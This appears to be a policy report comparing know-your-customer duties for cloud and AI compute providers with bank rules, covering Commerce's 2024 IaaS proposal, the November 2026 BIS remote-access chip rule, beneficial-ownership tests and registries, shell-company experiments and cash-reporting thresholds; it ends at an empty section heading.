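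In June 2026, financial regulators proposed an identification rule for companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the rule would cover only the issuer's direct customers, because the agencies considered a wider duty unfeasible. A cloud company is better placed to have its resellers' customers identified than a stablecoin issuer is to identify later holders of its tokens. Tokens can pass between strangers without a new contract with the issuer, but a reseller depends on its supplier for as long as its customers use the chips. The supplier can require identity checks in the contract and cut off a reseller that ignores them.

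### Certification and a way out

Each provider would certify its program to Commerce every year. It would describe its methods, state how many customers it had, list its foreign resellers, and report how many foreign accounts it could not verify and when it would close them. A new provider would have to file its certification before serving its first foreign customer. Commerce could then choose which providers to assess, or ask for an audit.

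Banks do not send their regulators an annual certificate of this kind under the identification rule, because examiners regularly inspect their programs in person. Commerce had no comparable staff of examiners for cloud companies. Certification is cheaper for the government, and the count of unverified accounts would have given Commerce useful data. But a provider that had never examined its customers closely could truthfully report few problems, much as bankers in the early 1980s filed few currency reports.

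The proposal also offered providers an alternative that banks do not have. A provider could be exempt from the identification and certification duties if Commerce approved its "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". Under such a program, the provider looks for warning signs, called red flags, and responds to them, for instance by monitoring or suspending an account. Senior management would have to approve and oversee the program. Commerce would also consider whether the provider shared threat data with other companies and voluntarily helped with criminal investigations.

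Commerce's exemption is based on the idea that a provider may catch more hackers by monitoring what accounts do than by collecting names, whereas banks have to do both. This seems sensible for ordinary hacking, because a provider can detect attack traffic from a server whatever name is on the account. The exemption suits AI training less well, because an exempt provider would still have had to report foreign customers who trained large models but would have had no general duty to find out which customers were foreign. The proposal would have reduced this gap by defining knowledge to include deliberate avoidance of the facts.

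### Special measures

The Commerce Secretary could also prohibit or set conditions on cloud accounts for people in a foreign country if a significant number of people there used US cloud services for hacking or offered those services to hackers. The Secretary could do the same to an individual foreign person or company with a record of such conduct. This power is evidently modeled on section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets the Treasury name a foreign bank or country as a "primary money laundering concern" and restrict US banks' dealings with it.

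Before acting, the Secretary would have to consult other departments and consider the effect on legitimate business. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce extended it. Under the rule's text, providers would have 180 days after the decision to comply, but Commerce's explanation gave 30. Either delay seems odd in a rule meant for people who can change servers in hours. Six months might give a hacker time to finish an operation and open new accounts under other names. The delay makes more sense for a measure against a country, where many innocent customers would need time to move their data.

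### Reports of AI training

The AI provisions had the least precedent in banking. A US provider would report to Commerce within 15 days whenever it knew, or had reason to know, of a deal that might let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. A foreign reseller would report to its US supplier, which would pass the report on to Commerce.

The report would identify the customer and its ultimate owner, and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the kind of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected the model's weights and list any thefts or other security failures of the past four years. A cloud company does not normally know such things about its customers and would have had to ask them.

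The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several examples of deals that would be reportable. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for computing power. The investor would have to report the deal if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a covered model. In another, a training run doesn't meet the technical conditions at first but becomes reportable when the developers change their methods partway through. The second example assumes a provider that follows its customer's work closely, as one that trains a model on contract would.

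The provider's duty to report a training run would depend on the run's size, not on signs of a crime, so it resembles the currency transaction report more than the suspicious activity report. The provider would not need permission to go ahead. Commerce would learn of a run soon after the deal and could then ask for more information. This makes the scheme weaker than licensing but much less disruptive for legitimate customers.

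Commerce left the exact technical conditions to later rules, but Executive Order 14110 had set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second. The customer's order for 2,000 chips would fall well short of both. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, 8.8 million chip-hours yield about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold. The provider would have had to verify a foreign customer's identity, but at that threshold it would not have had to report the training run.

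The maximum civil penalty for a violation was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, which for this order would be about $35 million. A person who willfully broke the rules could face a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

### Objections and replies

Some commenters told Commerce in 2021 that identity checks would not work because hackers could avoid them. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), which addressed the later proposal, the technology think tank ITIF supported the goal of keeping foreign actors from exploiting US cloud services but found "multiple deficiencies" that would make the proposed solutions ineffective. Commerce's answer was to let providers choose their own methods and have them update these every year as threats changed.

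That answer does not deal with stolen identities, and FinCEN's figures suggest how common those are. The critics are probably right about small accounts, because a hacker can use a stolen name and card for a few days and then discard them. The objection is much weaker for the 2,000-chip order, because the customer would have to keep up a false identity for six months while negotiating with a salesperson and paying about $18 million. A real front company would serve the customer better, and the provider would have to investigate the company's owners to expose it.

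Most commenters also expected the rule to be a burden. They reported that providers collected no common set of customer details and usually required little more than an email address and a means of payment. Commerce acknowledged the burden but refused to exempt small companies as a group, because attackers could then rent from them. That reason is sound for a rule against hackers but would be weaker for a rule limited to AI training, because a very small provider does not have enough chips for a large training run.

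Others worried about European and Californian privacy law. Commerce replied that those laws either did not protect the information or had exceptions that applied. It also proposed limiting access to employees who needed the records and requiring companies to protect the records, for example with encryption. Even so, the rule would have made companies keep names, payment details and login histories that they had not needed before, and such records attract thieves.

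Several commenters warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. Commerce promised to weigh competitive harm before imposing special measures, but not before imposing the ordinary identity checks. It agreed to exclude foreign subsidiaries of US companies after commenters argued that including them would exceed the president's order. A customer who disliked the checks could then have tried to avoid them by using a subsidiary with its own data center abroad, unless that subsidiary was reselling its parent's services.

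Some commenters opposed exempting any company from the rule, because the order was meant to stop the abuse of US cloud services and any exempt company would leave a gap. Others hoped Commerce would publish good practices that companies could follow instead of the rule. Commerce mostly sided with the second group, but it did not fully define the practices and asked the public which ones it should accept.

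### After the AI order was revoked

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he removed the instruction behind the AI training reports and the explicit instruction to make US providers responsible for their foreign resellers. He left in place Executive Order 13984, which he had issued in 2021 and which is the basis for the identity checks and the special measures. That order also covers people who sublease cloud services, so it may support some duties for resellers on its own.

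Revoking an executive order does not by itself withdraw a rule an agency proposed to carry it out. The agency can withdraw the proposal, revise it or leave it unfinished for years. Until Commerce issues a final rule, cloud companies have no duties under the proposal, and it is unclear whether the department intends to finish it. The government's newer rule on remote access to advanced chips is based on export controls instead.

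If Commerce finalized only the parts of the proposed rule that rest on the 2021 order, the reseller in the example would still have to identify its foreign customer. Checking the company's registration papers might not be enough, because a single foreign owner at the top of the ownership chain would bring the account under the rule. But that rule would not require either the reseller or the larger provider to report training runs to Commerce, however large.

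## Finding the real owner behind a company

The legal owner of the company ordering 2,000 chips is the shareholder named in its records, here the first holding company. The chip buyer's beneficial owners are the people at the end of the ownership chain. Control is the power to decide what the company does, and it can come from shares, a contract or a job, so a manager may control a company without owning any of it. Ownership and control don't depend on where the company has its headquarters, so a firm headquartered in Singapore can have an owner in Moscow and a chief executive in London. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips depends on the customer's ultimate parent, which is a company, whereas banks have to identify the people behind a customer.

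### The two tests in the bank rule

Banks have had to comply with FinCEN's 2016 due diligence rule since May 2018. The rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, uses two tests to identify a company's beneficial owners. The ownership test covers anyone who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 percent of the company. The control test requires the company to name one person with significant responsibility for running it, such as its chief executive or treasurer. Since at most four people can each own 25 percent, the bank collects between one and five names. If nobody owns that much, the bank needs only the control person, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*.

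Customers don't have to identify some owners, even those with large stakes. If a trust owns a quarter of the customer, the trustee counts as the owner, even though trustees manage property for someone else's benefit. If a regulated bank or a company with securities registered in the United States holds the stake, the customer doesn't have to say who owns that bank or company.

The bank collects the same details about each person named as it would about an individual customer, and verifies their identity in much the same way. It can accept a photocopied passport. But it does not have to verify that the person owns the company. According to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), the bank may rely on what the customer's representative certifies, without independently investigating the ownership structure, unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on the information. The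 customer may not name a nominee (someone who holds shares on another person's behalf), but the customer is responsible for obeying that ban.

### Multiplying down the chain

An indirect stake is the product of the percentages along the ownership chain, or the sum of those products if the person owns through more than one chain. In FinCEN's example, companies A and B each own half of the customer. Betty owns 40 percent of A and a third of B, so her stake is (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × ⅓), or 36⅔ percent, and the customer has to name her. Carl owns only a third of B, so his stake is 16⅔ percent, which is too little to require naming him.

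Suppose a founder owns 20 percent of the company that wants the chips, and a holding company owns the other 80 percent. A second holding company owns 60 percent of the first, and one woman owns 51 percent of the second.

| Person | Calculation | Stake in the customer | Named as an owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority owner of the second holding company | 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.51 | 24.5% | No |
| Minority owner of the second holding company | 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.49 | 23.5% | No |
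| Minority owner of the first holding company | 0.80 × 0.40 | 32% | Yes |
| Founder | 0.20 | 20% | No |

If voting rights are proportional to shares, the woman controls all three companies. She decides how the second holding company votes in the first, and so how the first votes in the customer. The ownership test identifies only an investor she can outvote. To satisfy the control test, the customer can name its chief executive, whom she can have dismissed. The customer could therefore fill in the bank's form truthfully without mentioning her.

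A longer chain makes this easier. With 51 percent at every step, two steps leave a person with 26 percent of the customer and three leave 13 percent. An extra shell company, one with no real business of its own, costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up online, according to Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*

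Banks are free to ask about smaller stakes. A threshold of 10 percent would catch the woman in this example, but not someone who held a bare majority at each of four steps and so owned less than 7 percent. Tracing the majority vote at each step, instead of multiplying the stakes, would catch both, but it would still miss a person whose power came from a loan or a private agreement.

### Asking for an anonymous company

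Someone who wants to hide behind a company usually buys one from a corporate service provider, a firm that forms companies for clients. FATF's standards require these firms to identify the real owner. The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted a confidential company to test whether the firms did so.

In the first round, around 2010 and 2011, the researchers sent 7,146 emails to almost 3,800 firms in more than 170 jurisdictions. Nearly half of the firms were in the United States. The emails came from 21 invented men with common names from their supposed home countries. Each said he wanted to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs private, and asked what a company would cost and which identity documents he would have to send. The researchers judged a reply mainly by whether the firm demanded government photo identification, usually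 a scan of a passport.

*The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary by the research network EGAP, reports that firms did not demand proper identification in 48 percent of their replies and asked for no documents at all in 22 percent.

The researchers also varied the emails at random to see what would make firms more careful. *Anonymous shell companies*, which reports one part of the project, covers 2,161 requests to 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Some emails mentioned the international rules, some added that breaking them could bring penalties, and some appealed to proper conduct. Across the whole sample, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) found little difference between how firms responded to these emails and to a neutral one, although the added messages did affect firms in tax havens.

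Other versions made the customer look dangerous or profitable. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) reports that hints of terrorism, or a mention of the US tax authority, led to fewer offers of an anonymous company but also to fewer replies that followed the rules. Some firms apparently avoided such a customer rather than ask him for a passport. An offer to pay extra made firms less likely to follow the rules.

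Contrary to what most people would expect, firms in tax havens followed the rules most often and firms in rich countries least often, with poor countries in between. According to EGAP, an untraceable company was three times as hard to get in a tax haven as in a rich country. This is probably because rich countries had spent years pressing tax havens to tighten their laws while neglecting their own. Using a database of the laws of 61 jurisdictions, Findley and colleagues found that by 2015 the havens had stricter rules on paper than most of the countries that had pressed them.

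Stricter law therefore seems to have had some effect in the havens. But a country's FATF grades are only weakly related to how its firms behave. Allred and colleagues compared their results with the grades for three relevant standards. Two of the grades did not predict firms' behavior, and the third, on whether authorities can find out who owns a company, explained less than 4 percent of the variation.

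In 2020 and 2021, Findley and colleagues repeated the exercise with 5,400 approaches, drawn from a larger pool of over 6,000 firms. Countries had adopted many new transparency rules in the meantime, but the researchers saw no improvement in compliance and thought it might have declined. The comparison is inexact because the pool of firms had changed.

In a separate experiment, "Banking Bad", the same researchers asked for corporate bank accounts instead of companies. This experiment accounted for more than two-thirds of the 18,710 emails in the later phase. They excluded it from the comparison over time because its results were not directly comparable with the first round's.

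The shell-company figures describe firms that sell companies, which nobody regulates in many jurisdictions, so they are not a failure rate for banks, which examiners inspect. The experiments recorded what firms said they would require, and a firm might have asked for more before completing the sale. Many firms never replied, for reasons the researchers could not fully establish. The findings still matter to anyone who relies on a company's paperwork, because the firm that produced it may never have learned who the owner was.

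### The US registry

A government registry of owners would let banks check what customers tell them about their ownership. Congress ordered one in the Corporate Transparency Act, passed together with the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. From January 2024, most small companies had to tell FinCEN who owned at least 25 percent of them and who exercised "substantial control". The bank rule requires only one control person, but the Act required companies to report everyone with substantial control, so the woman at the top of the chain would probably have had to be named. The registry was not public, but investigators could use it, and the Act allowed banks to consult it with the customer's consent.

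Opponents objected to the burden on businesses and to federal interference in company law, which US states have traditionally controlled. West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses* cites an estimate that 32.6 million businesses would have to register, and a FinCEN estimate that compliance would cost nearly $30 billion and take more than 150 million hours over the first two years. That is about $900 and five hours per business. In June 2026, more than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to the Act's constitutionality, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026).

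By then the Trump administration had already exempted most companies from the registry. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all domestic companies through an interim rule, and a final rule made the exemption permanent on August 14, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction still report, and they report only their foreign owners. A company formed in Delaware reports nothing, even if everyone behind it lives abroad, so the company in the example could avoid the registry by incorporating there.

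FinCEN also said it would delete what US persons had already reported. In the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the change as relief for millions of law-abiding business owners "without compromising our national security". FinCEN had limited other federal agencies' access to the remaining data, as Cohn (2026) reported in *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information*.

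Groups representing narcotics officers and former federal agents opposed the exemption, according to the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for corporate transparency. The coalition adds that FATF was evaluating the United States at the time and had made ownership transparency a priority. On October 27, 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that an agency cannot exempt nearly all the companies Congress meant to cover, and that deleting the data would break federal record-keeping law. They have asked the court to stop the deletion, but it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. If the states win, domestic companies may have to report again.

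### What banks still have to do

Banks must still identify the owners of their corporate customers, but since February 2026 they no longer have to do so each time a company opens another account. FinCEN called that repetition duplicative and now requires identification only when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for it.

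The proposal of November 17, 2026 would write this relief into the rule. WilmerHale welcomes that part because it sees little value in asking the same company the same questions again. The proposal would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of an owner's Social Security number. The IRS issues these taxpayer numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number. None of these changes would require a bank to check independently that the people named are the real owners. Comments on the proposal are due by January 19, 2027.

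### Registries in Europe

Since 2016, Britain has published a register of the people with significant control over companies, and anyone can search it for free. For years the registrar accepted what companies filed without checking it. Britain began requiring directors and owners to verify their identities only in November 2025.

The European Union went further in 2018 by ordering its members to open their ownership registers to the general public. On November 22, 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck that requirement down. It held that letting anyone look up an owner seriously interfered with privacy and data protection, and that interference on that scale was not strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their public registers within days. Authorities kept their access, as did banks carrying out customer checks. A 2024 EU law also grants access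 to people who can show a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate financial crime.

A cloud company is not a bank under these laws, so it might have to argue for access case by case. In the United States, New York now has its own registry law for limited liability companies, but it took effect with a narrower scope than lawmakers first intended (Pillsbury, 2026).

Registries depend largely on what companies report about themselves, so a dishonest owner can lie to the registrar as well as to the bank. Registries still help because the provider can compare a company's filing with what the company tells the provider, and the two statements were made at different times for different purposes. A false filing is also an offense, which prosecutors may find easier to prove than any crime the company was set up to commit.

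### What a compute provider could find out

A compute provider now has no federal registry in which to look up the foreign owners of an American company, so it would have to rely mainly on what the customer said. If a compute rule copied the bank standard, the provider could accept a signed list of owners, check a photocopied passport for each, and rent out the 2,000 chips without breaking the rule.

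A provider with few orders as large as this $18 million one could investigate the customer's ownership much more thoroughly than a bank could. It could ask for the share register and shareholder agreements of every company in the chain, have lawyers in both countries confirm them, and trace where the money came from. It could insist on meeting whoever approves the customer's budget. If all this cost $25,000, it would add less than 0.2 percent to the price of the order. The contract could also let the provider cut off access to the chips if the ownership changed or the stated ownership turned out to be false, and the provider would have six months to keep checking.

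Such an investigation would probably expose the woman with 24.5 percent, because the documents would show her majority. It would be less likely to expose a nominee who keeps a private agreement secret. A foreign military could also pay for a credible owner with a real office and a plausible business plan, and all the documents would be genuine.

Providers might not make the effort to identify the real owner. Asking for a passport takes a company-formation firm almost no effort, yet about half of the firms that replied did not ask properly, and the offer of extra money made compliance worse. An $18 million order is a much larger temptation, especially for a small reseller. A compute rule could reduce that temptation by listing the documents required above a certain order size and by giving the decision to someone whose pay does not depend on the sale.

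## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to advanced chips

Screening checks whether a customer belongs to a group that the law restricts, which often takes less information than identifying the customer. A shop selling alcohol has to know that a buyer is over 21 but doesn't need the buyer's name. Banks both verify the identity of every new customer and compare names with government lists.

The rule that the Commerce Department put into force on November 19, 2026 is about screening customers, whereas its 2024 proposal for cloud companies was mostly about identifying them. The new rule restricts the supply of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and has much less effect on other customers. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's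 *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Although the Treasury also oversees FinCEN, the rule borrows little from bank regulation.

### Why renting did not count as exporting

US export controls require a license to send certain goods to certain countries or buyers. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud did not fall under these controls, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also took the view that a foreigner's remote use of software on a US server was not an export as long as the user could not download the software.

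This position became much more important after October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China but left Chinese companies free to rent them abroad.

Since November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required a license to ship advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in an embargoed country or Macau, even if the company itself is located elsewhere. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore could not receive 2,000 chips without a license, but it could rent the same number from a nearby data center.

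### Red flags and the 2025 guidance

Export controls have their own "Know Your Customer" guidance, an appendix to the regulations that is much older than the restrictions on AI chips. Under it, an exporter can usually accept what a customer says about who will use a product and why. But the exporter has to inquire further if there is a red flag, such as a customer who is reluctant to discuss the product's use or has little business background. An exporter cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask.

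In May 2025 the bureau applied this approach to AI chips. On May 13 it announced that it would rescind and later replace the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. It also published guidance on keeping chips from reaching forbidden users. The legal summary *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* explains that exporters should get a data center to confirm in writing that it has the infrastructure to run the servers it is buying. A data center without enough power or cooling may be planning to send the servers elsewhere.

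Data centers with at least 10 megawatts of suitable capacity needed additional review because they might give countries of concern access to enough chips for AI training.

In a policy statement released with the guidance, the bureau warned that exporters might need a license if they knew a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese companies, and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A chip seller can rarely know how a future model will be used. The 2026 rule is easier to apply because it depends on where the customer is headquartered and the amount of computing power.

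### How section 744.24 works

The new control is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, but the bureau may revise it after reading public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

The section requires a license to export chips from the United States, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or make an in-country transfer, which means changing their user or use within a foreign country. The license is required if the chips are for a data center that will supply a significant amount of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a restricted company. Export rules often disregard small amounts of US content in foreign products, but under this section a US chip remains controlled even after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made server, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule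 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

An exporter needs a license under this section only if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips are for such a data center. The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that this is highly probable, and the government can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards or willfully avoids the facts.

Suppose a chip seller supplies a Japanese cloud company that has no Chinese customers. If the cloud company signs a Chinese customer a year later, the seller has not broken the rule. But the seller could hardly claim ignorance if it had read a business plan in which a Chinese company provided most of the revenue.

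**Headquarters and ultimate parent.** A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China, Russia and Iran. The test is the same as the 2023 test for physical shipments. A French engineer at a Chinese company's Paris subsidiary would be using computing power on behalf of a restricted company, but a Chinese citizen who founded a company in Paris would not, unless that company had a restricted parent.

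Under the rule, computing power is significant if its total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12,000,000. TPP measures a chip's speed, weighted by the number of bits in each operation, and the data center adds up the TPP of the chips involved. Because the threshold is based on capacity, it applies to running finished models as well as to training them, unlike most proposals for compute KYC.

The total measured against the threshold covers "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, so an operator cannot always avoid the threshold by using several buildings. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether the rule would treat them as one, and whether to keep the computing power for restricted customers separate. A cloud company could do this by assigning those customers to a facility that shares no work with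 the others.

**Later changes of use.** If a foreign data center begins to supply restricted companies above the threshold after the chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license, even if they had no part in the original sale. The Japanese cloud company would need a license before serving its new Chinese customer, although the chip seller needed none.

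The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that select products in an online shop or videos on a social media site. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts them on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

This exception is the hardest part of the rule to enforce. A Chinese social media company could rent chips to recommend videos and then use some of them to train a language model. Checking where the company is headquartered would not reveal the change, so the provider would have to monitor the work or rely on the customer's word.

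The bureau decides license applications case by case. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) was stricter about chip shipments to companies with headquarters or parents in these countries, and set a presumption of denial for many of those applications. The remote access rule combines gatekeeping with licensing, because the provider finds the restricted customer and the government decides whether to allow the service.

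**Existing services.** Data centers that were already supplying restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions". The deadline is a considerable change for legitimate operators, because in May 2026 the bureau had told them they did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice". They must have the license by the deadline, which depends partly on how fast the bureau works. Losing access to future chips would seriously threaten a cloud company, which has to keep buying new ones to stay competitive.

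The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The US government can therefore review many data centers in these countries before the chips arrive. Elsewhere it depends more on companies to screen their customers.

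### "Robust due diligence"

Data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries (which manufacture chips) must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in an embargoed country or Macau. This duty is wider than a bank's in one respect, because "any" sets no minimum stake, while a bank usually doesn't have to identify owners with less than 25 percent.

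The inquiry is also wider than the license requirement, which depends on where companies have their headquarters. Suppose a man in Shanghai owns 30 percent of a cloud customer whose headquarters and ultimate parent are in Germany. The provider should find out about him, but his stake alone doesn't make the customer a restricted company. It may be a reason to ask who really runs the business and from where, though the provider has to decide how much further to investigate.

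In its summary of the rule, the bureau does not specify which documents a provider should collect or how often it should repeat the check. A provider must also decide for itself whether it can accept a customer's signed statement about its owners. The older guidance would generally allow this if there were no red flags, but the word "robust" suggests that the bureau expects more.

The January 2026 rule on chip exports is more explicit than the November rule. It requires "rigorous" KYC procedures, and buyers must give the government a list of who will use their chips remotely. Under the November rule, a provider may be able to assess its remote users without reporting them to the government.

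Providers may therefore have to learn the standard from enforcement cases. Powers (2026) observes in *Mind the Gap* that Commerce is emphasizing enforcement of export controls while engaging less with industry. A large cloud company can hire lawyers to investigate ownership in several countries, but a small one may find it cheaper to refuse anyone with Chinese connections.

### Compared with a bank's duties

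The rule includes only part of what banks do, and it has no general customer identification program. A provider with too little computing power to exceed the threshold has no reason under this rule to verify anyone, and a large provider needs only enough information to establish whether a big customer is restricted. Millions of small customers therefore don't have to hand over their details, but the records would be little help in tracing a hacker who rented one server.

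The rule requires some continued monitoring, because customers and their owners can change. If a Chinese company bought a customer that was already renting 2,000 chips abroad, the data center could need a license to keep serving it. A provider that checked ownership only when it signed the contract would miss the acquisition. However, the rule does not require a full compliance program like a bank's.

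The rule has no counterpart to the suspicious activity report. If a provider suspects that a customer is a front for a Chinese company, it can refuse the order without telling anyone. The customer may then try another provider, which doesn't know about the first one's suspicions. A license application does inform the government, but a customer trying to hide its parent company is unlikely to encourage its provider to apply. Companies can also make voluntary disclosures to the bureau, but these concern their own violations rather than suspicious customers.

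Banking regulators regularly send examiners to inspect banks' customer checks, but the bureau does not do this with cloud companies. It mostly investigates possible violations, and it can punish a company for missing a restricted customer that the company should have noticed. Providers must keep export records for five years, so investigators could review them.

These omissions make sense for a rule aimed at a limited group of foreign companies. A Chinese technology company that rents chips under its own name is easy to recognize. The rule is much weaker against a front company, since nobody regularly tests whether providers can find the real parent, and providers do not learn of each other's suspicions.

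### The dispute over legal authority

Before November 2026, supporters of new legislation argued that the bureau lacked the power to control remote access. In June, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) wrote that the bureau had "no authority to require a license" when foreign adversaries used controlled chips through the cloud. In November, the bureau required licenses for some of these arrangements without a new law.

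The bureau calls the new control a "logical extension" of its existing ones. Its legal argument seems strongest for chips that have not yet left the United States, because shipping them abroad is clearly an export, and export controls have long depended on how the buyer will use a product. The argument is weaker for chips already in a foreign data center, because the bureau has to treat a new cloud customer as a change in the chips' use, and therefore as a transfer, even though the operator still has the chips and runs them as before.

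The rule's treatment of past services is its most doubtful part. Data centers presumably relied on the bureau's 2009 advice when they signed long contracts. Morrison Foerster calls several of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable". An operator would have good reason to object to being punished for a service that the government had told it was legal.

Such an operator might struggle to win in court. The export control statute exempts the bureau from most of the usual law on challenging regulations, so a company would probably have to argue that the bureau had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Many companies may prefer to ask for changes during the comment period, because they will need licenses from the same bureau later.

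The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, would settle much of this dispute. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), it would let the bureau regulate foreign persons' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. The bureau would no longer have to base its control on a chip's movement.

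Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored the Senate version, as Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports. The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it and the president signs it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The House vote suggests that a new version would have a good chance of passing. The November rule may make the bill seem less urgent, but doubts about the rule's legal basis are an argument for passing the bill.

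The bill would also cover computing power inside the United States. The November rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data center in Virginia. Wiley similarly concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud computing without entirely reversing it. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the Institute for Security and Technology describes US-hosted computing as a target of the bill and expects that implementing it would require more KYC-style checks.

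### Applying the rule to the order for 2,000 chips

Whether the rule covers the order for 2,000 chips depends first on where the chips are. If they are already in Virginia, it probably does not apply, even if the second holding company is headquartered in Shenzhen. This is strange, since the government can supervise a data center in Virginia much more easily than one abroad.

Suppose instead that the chips are in Japan. Each has a TPP of about 16,000, for a total of roughly 32 million, well above the threshold. If the second holding company is the customer's ultimate parent and has its headquarters in Shenzhen, providing the service requires a license. Selling through a reseller would not exempt the larger cloud provider, because the rule covers indirect access. The provider might not know who the final customer is, but a newly formed company ordering $18 million of computing power has little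 business background, which is a red flag. If the provider ignored it, its claim not to have known would be much less convincing.

The result changes if the second holding company has its headquarters in Dubai. The customer then passes the headquarters test, even if the woman who controls all three companies lives in Shanghai. A robust inquiry into ownership and control should identify her, and the provider should then ask whether the Dubai office manages anything. If the office is only a mailbox and she runs the business from Shanghai, the provider would have good reason to doubt that the headquarters is in Dubai. If Dubai has a real management team, the order could go ahead without a license under section 744.24, even though a person in China controls the customer.

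## Reporting thresholds and splitting activity to stay below them

The November 2026 chip rule and the oldest duty in US bank secrecy law both depend on a fixed threshold. A data center needs to know whether restricted companies are getting more than 12,000,000 TPP, and a bank needs to know whether a customer's cash comes to more than $10,000. Fixed thresholds are easy to apply and check, but they are also easy to learn, so people who want to avoid a rule can try to stay just below its threshold.

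### The $10,000 cash report

A bank must file a currency transaction report when someone's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in one business day. Congress left the amount to the Treasury, which set it in a 1972 regulation, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). In its filing, the bank identifies the person who handled the cash and anyone that person was acting for.

Since 1987, banks have also had to treat several cash transactions as one if they know that the transactions are by or for the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than $10,000 that day. Transactions at different branches and cash machines count toward the same total. If a restaurant's owner deposits $6,000 in the morning and her manager deposits $5,000 at another branch in the evening, the bank has to file a report. If the owner deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000,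 it does not, because the bank totals deposits and withdrawals separately.

A drug ring's runner who deposited $9,000 at each of 20 branches would now trigger a report for $180,000 if one bank owned all the branches and connected the deposits. If he used 20 different banks, each would receive only $9,000.

Banks interpret the 1987 rule differently. Some record who is making every cash transaction, one large bank starts at $500, and others wait until a transaction exceeds $10,000. One large bank told GAO of combined reports with more than 750 parties, which it splits by region. Investigators said the largest reports can mix unrelated transactions, which makes the money harder to trace.

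### Five decades of inflation

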